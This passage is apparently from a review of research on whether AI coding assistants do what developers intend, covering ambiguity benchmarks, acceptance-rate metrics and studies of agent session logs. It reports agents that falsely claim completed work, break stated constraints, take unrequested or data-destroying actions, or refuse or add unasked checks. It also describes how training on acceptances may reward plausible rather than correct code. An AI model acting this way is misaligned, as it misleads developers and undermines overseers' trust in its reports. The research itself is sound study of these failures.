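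Harder tasks needed more detailed prompts. On 60 problems in parallel programming, in which several parts of a program run at once, the same model solved 67% with the benchmark's original descriptions and 97% with the most detailed ones. The details that seemed to help most were exact inputs and outputs, the treatment of unusual cases, and a breakdown into steps. A developer who can supply all of these details has already done much of the programming. The 97% is partly a result of the study's method, because the researchers rewrote the detailed descriptions until this model could solve the problems from them.

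The best counterargument, which the same results support, is that short requests can succeed because the developer and the model already share so much context. The parallel-programming model solved 48% of those problems from the header and imports alone. A name like `prefixSum` identifies a standard operation, so a programmer who knows the term needs no further description. Larger models also needed less detail to reach a given score. In a real project, the surrounding code supplies types, names and examples of similar functions, so "add a test for this" may be a complete request.

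The reply holds when the developer wants the usual thing and the context contains the relevant facts. It fails for the shop's ratings unless the model also receives the comment that explains the zeros. In practice, developers have difficulty because they have to know which of their wishes are unusual.

### Clear requests that the model gets wrong

A model can write a wrong program even when the request is clear. In 2021, Chen and colleagues gave Codex chained instructions that left little to interpret. The instructions combined simple text operations from a set of 13, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of 2.5, a model that passes 60% of one-step tasks would pass 24% of two-step tasks and less than 4% of four-step tasks.

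In both the Codex problem and the email example, the chance of success falls because several probabilities multiply. A competent programmer could follow the chain of operations in the Codex problem without asking anything, so a more capable model can solve it from the same request. But nobody could be sure how to treat the email addresses, so even a more capable model would still need information about what the developer wants.

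The two problems are easy to confuse because a developer sees only that the code is wrong. In the sessions collected by Tang and colleagues, one developer asked, "Why aren't you following @user-preferences.mdc right now?" The developer had evidently written the preferences down, so adding detail to the next request would have been the wrong fix.

Current agents can carry out much longer instructions, and those in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* passed the ordinary tests on most of their tasks. Listing every requirement in a prompt may still cause trouble. When Yang, Shi and colleagues increased the number of requirements in a prompt from 1 to 19, the rate at which models met the stated requirements fell by up to 19%. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, on tasks other than writing code, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how the coding agents of late 2026 would perform.

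### A test with deliberately ambiguous requests

Yang, Xie and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of ambiguity by changing only the wording of a task. They took 1,304 Python problems from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and BigCodeBench, whose problems use libraries more. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each description four times, each time introducing one of four flaws: an ambiguous word, ambiguous grammar, an ambiguous phrase or a missing detail. They checked 1,312 of the 5,216 rewrites by hand, which took more than 246 hours.

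Six models then each wrote five programs for every original and rewritten description, and the researchers ran the original tests on all of them. On average, ambiguity lowered pass@1 by 7.2 percentage points. The table covers the problems whose rewritten descriptions the researchers had checked, and averages the change over the four types of ambiguity.

| Model | HumanEval+, original wording | Change with ambiguity (points) | BigCodeBench, original wording | Change with ambiguity (points) |
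|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 34% | −4.2 | 6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 69% | −5.6 | 43% | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 73% | −7.8 | 45% | −29.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 77% | −12.7 | 41% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | −2.8 | 34% | −4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | −6.2 | 48% | −4.8 |

GPT-4 lost 27 to 32 points on BigCodeBench under every type of ambiguity, on both the checked and the unchecked problems, while no other model lost much more than 10 on that benchmark. GPT-4's loss barely varied with the type of ambiguity, which suggests some other cause, perhaps in how the researchers' software handled its answers. Without GPT-4's BigCodeBench results, the average loss across the study is about 4.4 points.

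The researchers conclude that ambiguity hurts highly advanced models most, but this finding depends largely on the results for GPT-4, the oldest of the six models tested. The newer DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost less performance. All six came out between March 2023 and January 2025, so the study doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

A failed test in this study doesn't always mean that the model made a mistake, because the tests accept only the request's original meaning. One rewritten request asks for the product of a number's digits, but its tests accept only the product of the odd digits, which no sensible reader would guess. Another asks the model to remove duplicates, and its tests require the less common reading, which is to remove every copy of a repeated number.

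Other features of the test make ambiguity look less harmful than it is. The rewritten requests kept the original function names, and HumanEval has been public since 2021, so a model may have recalled the original problem and ignored the new wording. Some rewritten requests may also be less ambiguous than intended. In the paper's example of unclear grammar, the two programs meant to give different results return the same list for the sample input when run in standard Python.

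Ambiguity also made the models less consistent. On HumanEval+, the share of pairs of programs from the same model that gave different test results rose from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3. Disagreement between programs can therefore be a sign of an unclear request, but not a reliable one. On the checked BigCodeBench problems, programs from different models disagreed in 51% of pairs when the wording was clear, and ambiguity raised this only to 57%.

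Asking the models directly whether a description was ambiguous worked no better. Only about half of the descriptions they flagged were ambiguous. Since half of the descriptions in each comparison were ambiguous, flagging all of them would have done as well. Claude 3.5 came close to this, flagging at least 94% of the ambiguous descriptions and nearly as many of the clear ones. An assistant that relied on it would have asked for clarification on almost every request.

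## What acceptance of a suggestion does and does not show

An inline completion usually appears without a request, so the company that makes the assistant has no statement of intent to compare it with. The company can record whether the developer pressed Tab to accept the completion. Companies use the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept, to compare versions of a product and decide which suggestions to display.

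In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of 27% for GitHub Copilot. De Moor and colleagues, who quote that figure as 27.5%, give about 30% for JetBrains' cloud completion in 2026. These two rates don't show how much completion improved in four years, because acceptance also depends on the length of the suggestions, the programming language and how readily the editor displays a suggestion. Copilot users in the United States also accepted more suggestions at weekends (23.5%) than during working hours (21.2%).

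### How the rate can rise while the tool helps less

Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and developers accept 30. The tool's maker then hides the 50 that look least promising, and developers accept 25 of the remaining 50. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, but developers lose five suggestions they would have used.

Ziegler and colleagues warn that splitting suggestions also raises the acceptance rate. Suppose the editor shows the first half of each suggestion, and shows the second half only if the developer accepts the first. Developers who want the same 30 suggestions as before now press Tab 60 times, while the number of rejections stays the same.

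| Version of the tool | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Half of the suggestions hidden | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Each suggestion split in two | 130 | 60 | 46% |

Hiding half of the suggestions may still be worthwhile, since it also spares developers 45 unwanted interruptions. The acceptance rate can't show whether it is, because it doesn't measure how much a good suggestion helps developers or how much a bad one hinders them.

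The acceptance rate also doesn't show how many of the accepted suggestions were correct. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, ten minutes after accepting suggestions, the average developer had left 46% of them exactly as they were and 76% mostly unchanged. An edit doesn't prove that a suggestion was wrong, and unchanged code may contain a bug that nobody has noticed. The ten-minute figures also don't show whether the code survives in later commits.

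The same study provides the best evidence for using the acceptance rate. The researchers matched usage records for about 2,000 developers with their answers to a productivity survey. The acceptance rate predicted how productive developers felt better than any other measure, while the share of accepted code that stayed unchanged barely predicted it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that code which needs changes can be a useful template, whereas a perfect but obvious line saves only a few keystrokes. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in the answers. How productive developers felt can also differ from how much they got done.

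### Speeding up known work and exploring unknown work

Accepting a suggestion can mean different things. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, mostly from universities, use Copilot while explaining what they were doing. They distinguish two ways of working, which they call acceleration and exploration.

In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and uses the assistant to type it faster. Participants judged suggestions quickly by looking for the function names or the loop they expected. They often accepted single-line completions but disliked longer ones, even when part of the code was useful. One participant wanted a single function call, got a large block of code, and deleted everything except the first line.

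In exploration, the programmer uses the assistant to work out how to proceed. Participants wrote comments as prompts, compared several suggestions, read the code line by line and looked up documentation. They were also more willing to accept code that was partly wrong. One accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify. Another accepted 15 lines, kept the outline and deleted the contents of every branch.

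In acceleration, acceptance is better evidence that a suggestion matches the programmer's intent, because the programmer has a specific line in mind to compare it with. In exploration, acceptance may only mean that the code is a reasonable place to start. Rejection is ambiguous too. A programmer in a hurry may reject correct code because it is too long to read.

Programmers who were exploring checked suggestions more carefully, but they were also less able to recognise a mistake. Some gained confidence when the same function appeared in several suggestions, although all the suggestions came from the same model. One participant accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant spent a long time on an unrelated fix and never completed the task.

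### Accepting first and checking later

Developers sometimes accept a suggestion before they have decided whether it is right. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers at a large company to complete a short task with Copilot, then watch a recording of the session and label what they had been doing at each point. Checking suggestions took 22% of the time, more than any other activity.

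The participants labelled 61 times when they had put off checking a suggestion, compared with roughly 350 accepted suggestions in total. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

Programmers can have good reasons to accept a suggestion before checking it. Some find code easier to read once it is in the file, where the editor colours it. Copilot also often suggested one line at a time, and some lines make no sense alone. In one example from the study, one suggestion ends with an open bracket, and another calls a function that Copilot has not written yet. The programmer has to accept the line to see what comes next. Unfinished suggestions like these would need more editing whenever they were checked, so the gap between 53% and 18% doesn't show that postponing the check caused mistakes.

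Developers sometimes accept a suggestion before they have finished checking it, so the acceptance rate includes code they haven't yet decided to keep. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants who did this checked the code immediately after accepting it only about half the time. They spent an average of 3.3 seconds checking such a suggestion before pressing Tab, or 15.2 seconds with later checking included. The researchers conclude that postponed checks inflate acceptance rates. More than half of the participants had never used Copilot before, so experienced users may behave differently.

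### Suggestions that were wrong on purpose

A more direct way to test whether people check suggestions is to insert wrong ones. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, did this with 55 students in a first-year Java course. The students had up to an hour to solve the rainfall problem, a classic beginner exercise. A VS Code extension gave them one-line suggestions from Google's Gemini 3 model.

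Sometimes the extension instead showed a line that did not fit what the student was trying to do, such as `count--` where the program needed `count++`. The researchers called these lines attention checks and did not warn the students about them. A student failed a check by pressing Tab or typing out the wrong line without changing it right away.

Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab tended to fail a larger share of the checks (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Those who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail somewhat fewer (−0.26). The share of checks students failed was only weakly correlated with how many tests their finished programs passed (−0.17), and with 55 students, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance.

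The 0.73 correlation is less informative than it looks, because failing a check itself means accepting a suggestion. Suppose one student accepts 60% of ordinary suggestions and 30% of wrong ones, while another accepts 20% and 10%. Both accept wrong suggestions half as often as ordinary ones, so they are equally good at telling the two apart, but the first fails three times as many checks. A class of such students would produce a high correlation even if the heavy users were no more careless than the rest. Comparing each student's acceptance rate for wrong suggestions with their rate for ordinary ones would be a better test.

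A student who failed a check may still have found the mistake later. Students who ran their programs more often tended to fail more checks, perhaps because they accepted lines quickly and relied on testing to find errors. That habit would also help explain why failed checks had so little effect on the final result.

The experiment used one exercise in one course, and Hutchison and colleagues note that planted errors don't fully reproduce the errors a model makes. The assistant's own mistakes can be harder to spot than a reversed counter, which is easy to see once somebody looks, because the model writes the code that usually comes next.

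### Confidence in insecure or slow work

Developers who have checked their code can still be wrong about it. The best-known evidence, now mainly of historical interest, is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), in which Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Participants who could use an assistant based on a version of Codex wrote less secure code than the others and were more likely to believe it was secure.

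*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect on security. In an experiment with 58 students writing C, those with an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. The two studies don't directly contradict each other because they used different tasks. *Lost at C* also did not test whether assistants make people overconfident.

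More recent studies have found other kinds of misplaced confidence. De Moor and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had been about 20% slower. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the agreeable and the corrective chatbot similarly. Neither study replicates the finding about security, but both suggest that a developer's satisfaction is a poor measure of an assistant's value.

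### Filters that decide what to display

Companies nevertheless use acceptance to train the filters that decide whether to show a suggestion. Such a filter makes sense because a suggestion takes time to read, and it saves time only if the developer accepts it and then has less left to do.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, express this as a threshold. The editor should hide a suggestion if the probability that the developer will accept it is below

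p* = (time to check + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code after rejecting − time to edit it after accepting)

Suppose a suggestion takes 1 second to arrive and 5 seconds to check, the developer would need 40 seconds to write the code by hand, and an accepted suggestion needs 10 seconds of editing. The editor should then show the suggestion only if the probability of acceptance is above 6/(40 − 10), or 20%. If the code contains a subtle bug and needs 35 seconds of repair instead, the threshold rises to 6/(40 − 35), or 120%, so the editor should hide the suggestion even if the developer is certain to accept it.

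The rule takes account of incorrect code in theory, but the researchers could not predict editing or checking times well enough, so their filter relies only on the probability of acceptance. They trained it on suggestions that 535 Copilot users at Microsoft had accepted or rejected. Its inputs included the nearby code, the suggestion and its length, Copilot's confidence and the developer's last five actions.

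On past data, the filter could hide 52.9% of suggestions, and developers had rejected 91.3% of those. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. The figure is too high because their formula subtracts too few of the accepted suggestions. Out of 1,000 suggestions, developers accepted 225. The filter would hide 529, including 46 that developers had accepted, which leaves 179 accepted out of 471, or 38%. Developers would therefore lose about one in five of the suggestions they had accepted. A more cautious setting would have hidden a quarter of all suggestions, including about 6% of the accepted ones.

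*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that blocks some requests for suggestions before the model writes anything. Its inputs include typing speed, pauses, the number of errors in the file and how many recent suggestions the developer accepted, but not the text of the code or the prompt. Once installed, the filter blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

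The filter can't explain the whole rise. If it had blocked 35% of requests without losing any suggestion developers would have accepted, the acceptance rate would have reached only about 28%. Developers also accepted more suggestions per 100 requests than before (22 instead of 18), and a filter that only blocks requests can't cause that. Only nine people used the tool regularly, and the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning developers at random, so the developers may have got used to the tool or moved on to easier work.

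JetBrains did compare separate groups of users. In de Moor and colleagues' trials, filters trained on accepted and rejected suggestions raised the acceptance rate by a relative 33 to 48%, but the share of code written by completion fell. The fall was not statistically significant, though it fits the invented example of the tool that hides half of its suggestions. Instead of hiding a doubtful suggestion, an editor could show it and highlight the uncertain parts.

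*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a filter can predict acceptance with little information about the code. The study used about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at one company. Its model has 12 inputs, none of which measures whether the suggestion is correct. The most important are the editor version and the developer's past acceptance rate. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the model correctly predicted 92.2% of outcomes.

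It also scored 97.3% on a set with the natural mix of accepted and rejected suggestions, but that is less impressive because always predicting rejection would be right about 90% of the time, judging by the other reported figures. The editor version may also be so useful for prediction because it indicates the version of the language model, and that link may not exist elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues call the match between the code and the developer's intent "unobservable" when the model writes the code.

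What the developer is doing at that moment affects acceptance as well. In the 2023 filter study, the researchers also trained a predictor on the labelled sessions of the 21 programmers. It was right 62% of the time without the labels and 84% of the time with them. A developer may reject a good suggestion because it arrives while they are thinking about something else.

### Does training on acceptance reward correct code?

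The same records can also be used to train a model. According to de Moor and colleagues, the makers of the Cursor editor train its completion policy by reinforcement learning on live acceptances and rejections. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the reward in this case depends on whether the developer accepts the suggestion.

Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 study shows one way this could go wrong. The researchers cut off each of the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval after every token, producing fragments that ranged from the first token to the complete solution. They then used a model trained on Copilot users' decisions to pick the fragment of each solution that a developer would be most likely to accept.

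When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the model selected a fragment from the first fifth of the code for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it selected a single token. Every fragment came from a correct solution, so avoiding errors does not explain these selections. A short piece of code gives the developer less to object to. The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had selected for display, which may also have encouraged the preference for short fragments. When the prompt contained only the problem's description, the model did not clearly favor them.

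Developers could also accept familiar code more often than correct code. Suppose a model can offer the online shop's developer two versions of `average_rating`, one that includes the zeros and one that removes them. A developer who has forgotten that a zero means "no rating" may find it odd to remove the zeros, and so accept the first version more often. Training on those decisions would teach the model to leave the zeros in.

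Training on accepted suggestions should still improve whatever a developer can judge before pressing Tab. Programmers in acceleration know what they want, and their decisions provide information that public code lacks, such as a project's naming conventions or the function a team prefers. This training does little for errors that appear only when the program runs, and it can make them more common if the faulty version looks more natural. None of these filter studies ran the accepted code, so they can't show how often that happens.

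Mozannar and colleagues (2022) recommend counting only accepted suggestions that are still in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes. This would exclude code that the developer soon deletes and allow for some of the postponed checks. But the faulty `average_rating` would still count as a success, because it runs without errors and nothing is likely to remind the developer about the zeros within ten minutes.

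## What recorded sessions and committed code show

Pressing Tab shows that a developer accepted a suggestion, but not why. Sessions with chat assistants and agents are more informative, because a developer who dislikes the result often types what is wrong with it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for such objections in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories.

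The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026, and developers had made all of them public. About 72% come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files. The rest come from an early release of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions with agents that developers run from the command line.

### How the study finds a breakdown

Tang and colleagues count a visible breakdown when an agent departs from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer then corrects it or objects. They don't count cases where the developer quietly fixes the code or closes the chat. They call these breakdowns misalignment, but their definition, unlike the one in the 2021 Codex paper, doesn't depend on whether the model could have done better.

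GPT-5.4 processed each session as a whole, since an objection in the eighth message may make sense only beside an instruction in the third. It produced 29,896 candidate records, each with quotations from the session. The researchers inspected 100 of them and found two recurring errors. GPT-5.4 flagged behaviour that the developer had not objected to, and it recorded as agent faults things that could not be established from the log.

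They therefore ran GPT-5.4 a second time and told it to reject any record whose quotations did not support its claim. This pass kept 16,118 records (54%). Of the rejected records, 36% claimed that an agent had not carried out some action, although many tools leave file edits and commands out of the chat history. Another 39% criticised the agent's choices or style when the developer had not complained. A rejected record doesn't prove that the work went well, since some of the agents that seemed to have skipped an edit presumably did skip it.

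Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining records. They confirmed that every quotation was in the original session and judged whether each record described a real breakdown. They disagreed on six, settled those by discussion, and accepted 93% of the 200 (95% confidence interval 89 to 96%). At that rate, about 1,100 of the 16,118 records are false.

To estimate how many breakdowns the method missed, which precision doesn't measure, the reviewers rated the results for 30 sessions from 0 (valid breakdowns missed) to 2 (all found). The average was 1.77, which suggests good coverage but can't be converted into a percentage. The choice of language model seems to matter little. On 500 sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 breakdowns and GPT-5.4 found 340.

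### Seven forms of breakdown

GPT-5.4 also labelled the form and cause of each breakdown. The table shows how common each form was, with an example from the study.

| Form | All | Editor | Command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | Asked for a minimal database change to one column, an agent built a full migration process |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | Asked for pagination, an agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls |
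| False report of progress | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | An agent reported all ten tasks complete, but the feature failed because a database column was missing |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | An agent added a test that expected 1961 where the function returns 1936 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | An agent blamed old settings for build errors that came from the project's own files |
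| Unrequested action | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | Asked why one slide was in landscape format, an agent changed the format |
| Faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | An agent joined two commands with `&&` in a terminal that does not accept it |

The shares add up to about 131%, including 0.34% for other forms, because a breakdown can have several labels. About 70% of breakdowns have one label and nearly 30% have two. The slide example has two because the agent acted without a request and guessed wrongly what the developer wanted. In 28% of the false reports, the agent had also broken a constraint; for instance, it reported that it had met a condition when it had not.

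Most breakdowns did no harm beyond lost time and trust. About 8.5% damaged code or another system, and in 11 cases the damage was hard to reverse. Of the breakdowns where the session shows how the problem ended, the agent fixed 91% after the developer objected and corrected 3% on its own. These figures are a poor measure of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because they usually exclude errors that an agent fixes before the developer objects.

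### Stated rules and unstated wishes

Agents broke developers' stated rules more often than they misread developers' intent. GPT-5.4 traced only 44.10% of the misread-intent breakdowns to an underspecified request. In the rest, the log showed a different cause or none. Underspecified requests account for 15% of all breakdowns, so on these figures clearer requests would have prevented a minority of them.

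The labels for causes are less reliable than those for forms. GPT-5.4 agreed with the final human labels on 72% of causes and 84% of forms, and the two human reviewers agreed with each other on only 65% of causes. The most common cause listed for broken constraints, at 74%, is "instruction-following failure". That label applies when an agent received a clear instruction and the log shows no reason why it didn't follow it, so the label mostly restates the problem.

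In 5% of broken constraints, the agent followed its usual practice instead of the developer's preference. Some agents refused to use a recent model that they did not recognise. Others added checks to scripts that the developer had asked them to keep minimal.

Session logs probably also undercount vague requests. Developers can point to a stated rule when the agent breaks it, but if they see that their request was unclear, they may just add the missing detail, which the study treats as normal work.

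It can also be hard to tell a stated rule from an unstated wish. In the researchers' main example of a broken constraint, an agent's changes to a login service destroyed user data, and its next changes would have deleted the accounts again. None of the quoted messages contains an earlier instruction to leave the accounts alone. The record describes the constraint as something the agent should have inferred after the first loss.

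These doubts affect the exact shares more than the general finding that many failures occur after the developer has said what they want, so better wording would not prevent those failures.

### Editor and command-line sessions

Editor sessions had about 13 breakdowns per 100 developer messages, and command-line sessions had about 5. Broken constraints made up nearly half of the command-line breakdowns but were still less frequent there, at roughly 2.5 per 100 messages compared with 4 in editors. However, a single command-line message may start much more work, so the rate per message doesn't show which setting is safer.

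In command-line sessions, 31% of damaging breakdowns affected other parts of the project or its history, compared with 13% in editor sessions. Outside systems, such as a live website, were affected in 8% of damaging breakdowns in command-line sessions and 2% in editor sessions. Command-line agents more often publish code and change outside services, so their mistakes can spread further.

The two groups also differ in their agents, tasks and dates. About 80% of the command-line sessions used Claude Code, while most editor logs don't record which agent was used. The main differences remained when the researchers compared only SpecStory sessions, so the source of the logs can't fully explain them.

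Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns fell by about 12 per 100 messages on the researchers' trend line. Some of this drop may reflect the growing share of command-line sessions, but even a complete switch from editors to the command line would account for only about 8 of the 12.

Over the same period, broken constraints and false reports grew as shares of all breakdowns, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested actions shrank. Because total breakdowns fell, neither of the growing problems necessarily became more frequent. The rise in broken constraints is statistically significant within both editor and command-line sessions, but the rise in false reports is not significant within either. Much of the rise in false reports may therefore come from the move to command-line agents.

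Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which tests can measure, more than following constraints or reporting honestly. This would explain the pattern, but session logs can't confirm it.

### Pushback and surviving code in SWE-chat

In the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, developers pushed back in 41% of turns, and 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits. Later papers often quote these figures. In the September release, which has more than three times as many sessions, the figures are 46% and 59%. Developers interrupted the agent in another 4.5% of turns.

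Developers often object to code, have it corrected and then keep it, so pushback and code survival can rise together. Between April and September, the sample grew from 205 to 707 repositories and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the new figures don't show that agents improved.

Tang and colleagues found 5 breakdowns per 100 messages in command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat. This is far below the 46% pushback rate, mainly because the two studies count different things. If a developer writes "wrong file", "still the wrong file" and "same error", Baumann and colleagues count three pushbacks, while Tang and colleagues may count one breakdown.

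Pushback also includes changes of mind. The instructions for SWE-chat's classifier include the example "on second thought, skip the tests", which doesn't imply that the agent did anything wrong. Tang and colleagues' second pass explains less of the gap, since their rate would have been only about 10 per 100 messages without it.

The classifiers also had different instructions for doubtful cases. Baumann and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it to lean towards labelling an unclear message as pushback if it contained words such as "undo" or "broken". Its labels matched human labels on 79% of messages, whereas two people's labels matched on 94%. Tang and colleagues told their model to leave out doubtful cases. The 46% therefore likely overestimates how often agents fail, and the 5% likely underestimates it.

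Baumann and colleagues measured how much agent-written code survived by replaying each agent's edits in order and comparing the result with the commit. Developers deleted 30% of the agent-written lines. The agent or the developer overwrote most of the other lines that didn't survive. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

Survival was 65% when the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code and 56% when the developer and agent both contributed. The agents may have done better work in those sessions, or the developers may have checked less of it. Like the acceptance rate, survival is weak evidence that code is correct.

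The survival figure also leaves out some of the worst sessions. If a developer abandons everything an agent wrote, the session never reaches a commit, so it doesn't enter the collection. The sample consists of people who chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Private company projects might give quite different results.

### False reports of completed work

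A false report of success can do more harm than the bug itself, because it gives the developer a reason not to check. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied such reports in SWE-chat. They began with 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success.

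In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The code had skipped every database command because each one began with a comment. On average, developers took 4.3 further turns to sort out a false claim.

Yang, He and colleagues then sampled 435 work reports, regardless of whether anyone had complained. In 37% of them, at least one claim contradicted the session's records or went beyond what they supported. This standard is broad, since one unsupported sentence in a long report is enough for it to count.

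Tang and colleagues' figures work out to about 18 breakdowns involving false reports per 100 sessions. Yang, He and colleagues found problems about twice as often, even though they examined only one report per session. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many false claims go unchallenged.

The rate is far lower if only the worst cases count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. To count as severe, a false claim had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as hiding that untested code had gone live. One agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it could not see the page, which the judge counted as overselling but not as severe.

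Errors in these reports tend to occur when the agent claims success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared final reports with records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent's admission of failure is more trustworthy than its claim of success.

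AI companies now track the problem too. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task is complete. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a misaligned behaviour in coding sessions.

The records of a session are often enough to expose a false claim. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim with the work recorded before it. Its macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was instead given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

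A program can also fail without the developer noticing. Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools in 2025. In a journal app, the agent used a placeholder instead of a real access key for the service that writes summaries. Every request failed, and the app displayed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". A developer who mistook this for a real summary would have no reason to object, so a study of visible breakdowns would miss the failure.

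### Defects that stay in committed code

Researchers can find problems in committed code even if nobody has complained about them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 302,600 commits that named one of five AI assistants as an author or co-author. The commits came from 6,299 public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). The researchers ran static analysers, which look for known problems without running the code, on each changed file before and after the commit. They counted a problem as new if it appeared only afterwards and on a line that the commit had changed.

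About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables or code that silently ignores every error. Code smells make working code harder to maintain. Another 6.0% of the problems were likely to make the program fail, and 4.7% were security risks. In a manual check of 99 problems, 86% were real.

Most of the problems likely to cause failures were references to undefined names. In Intel's `librealsense`, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and a maintainer fixed the error three weeks later. In `firecrawl`, a tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin passed a variable called `cache` that did not exist, and the fix took 42 days. Both are code hallucinations, but they conflict with the project's own code rather than with a public library.

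The researchers then looked for each problem in the latest version of its repository and found 22.7% still there. Older problems were not consistently less likely to survive:

| Time since the commit | Problems still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

One possible reason is that maintainers remove many problems soon after the commit and rarely return to the rest. But the groups contain different projects and assistants, so the table doesn't follow one set of problems over time. A problem also counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, perhaps for an unrelated reason.

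The 22.7% figure is uncertain. Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 problems they checked by hand were still present, about twice the overall rate. Either the sample was unusual, or a few commits with very many problems lower the overall rate.

The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 removed and 432,748 added), but they added more likely failures than they removed, and about 1.5 security risks for every one they removed. The method slightly favours the assistants because it counted a new problem only if it was on a changed line, but counted a removed problem anywhere in the file. The small net reduction in code smells is therefore unreliable, and the net increases in security risks and likely failures may be larger than reported.

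Static analysers also miss most failures of intent, including the one in `average_rating`.

Liu and colleagues don't compare these commits with human ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace in the commit. Baumann and colleagues found that commits in which the agent wrote nearly all the code added 0.76 security warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.08 when the developer wrote all of it. The ratio is about 9, but they give it as 3.8 in their introduction and don't explain the difference. A third of the warnings came from a single rule about automated build scripts, and developers may have given agents the kinds of work in which such warnings are common.

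People also forget instructions, misread requests and report work as finished too early. None of these studies compared agents with human colleagues given the same requests, so the session logs can't show whether agents make these mistakes more often.

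## When an assistant should ask a question

A question can supply what a request leaves out, but it also takes the developer's time. *Value of Information* (2026) takes a rule for this choice from decision theory and applies it to conversations between people and AI agents. The agent should ask if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking:

gain = expected value of the best program after the answer − expected value of the best program now

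The agent picks the question with the largest gain after subtracting its cost, and stops when no question is worth asking.

In the earlier email example, the assistant had a 34% chance of matching the developer's wishes on all three choices (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). If it asks about the least certain choice, how to treat capital and small letters, that chance rises to 56% (0.8 × 0.7). Asking about one of the other two would raise it only to 48% or 42%. If a wrong program wastes ten minutes of the developer's time, the 22-point gain saves about 2.2 minutes on average. The question is therefore worth asking if it takes 30 seconds to answer, but not if it disrupts the developer's concentration for five minutes.

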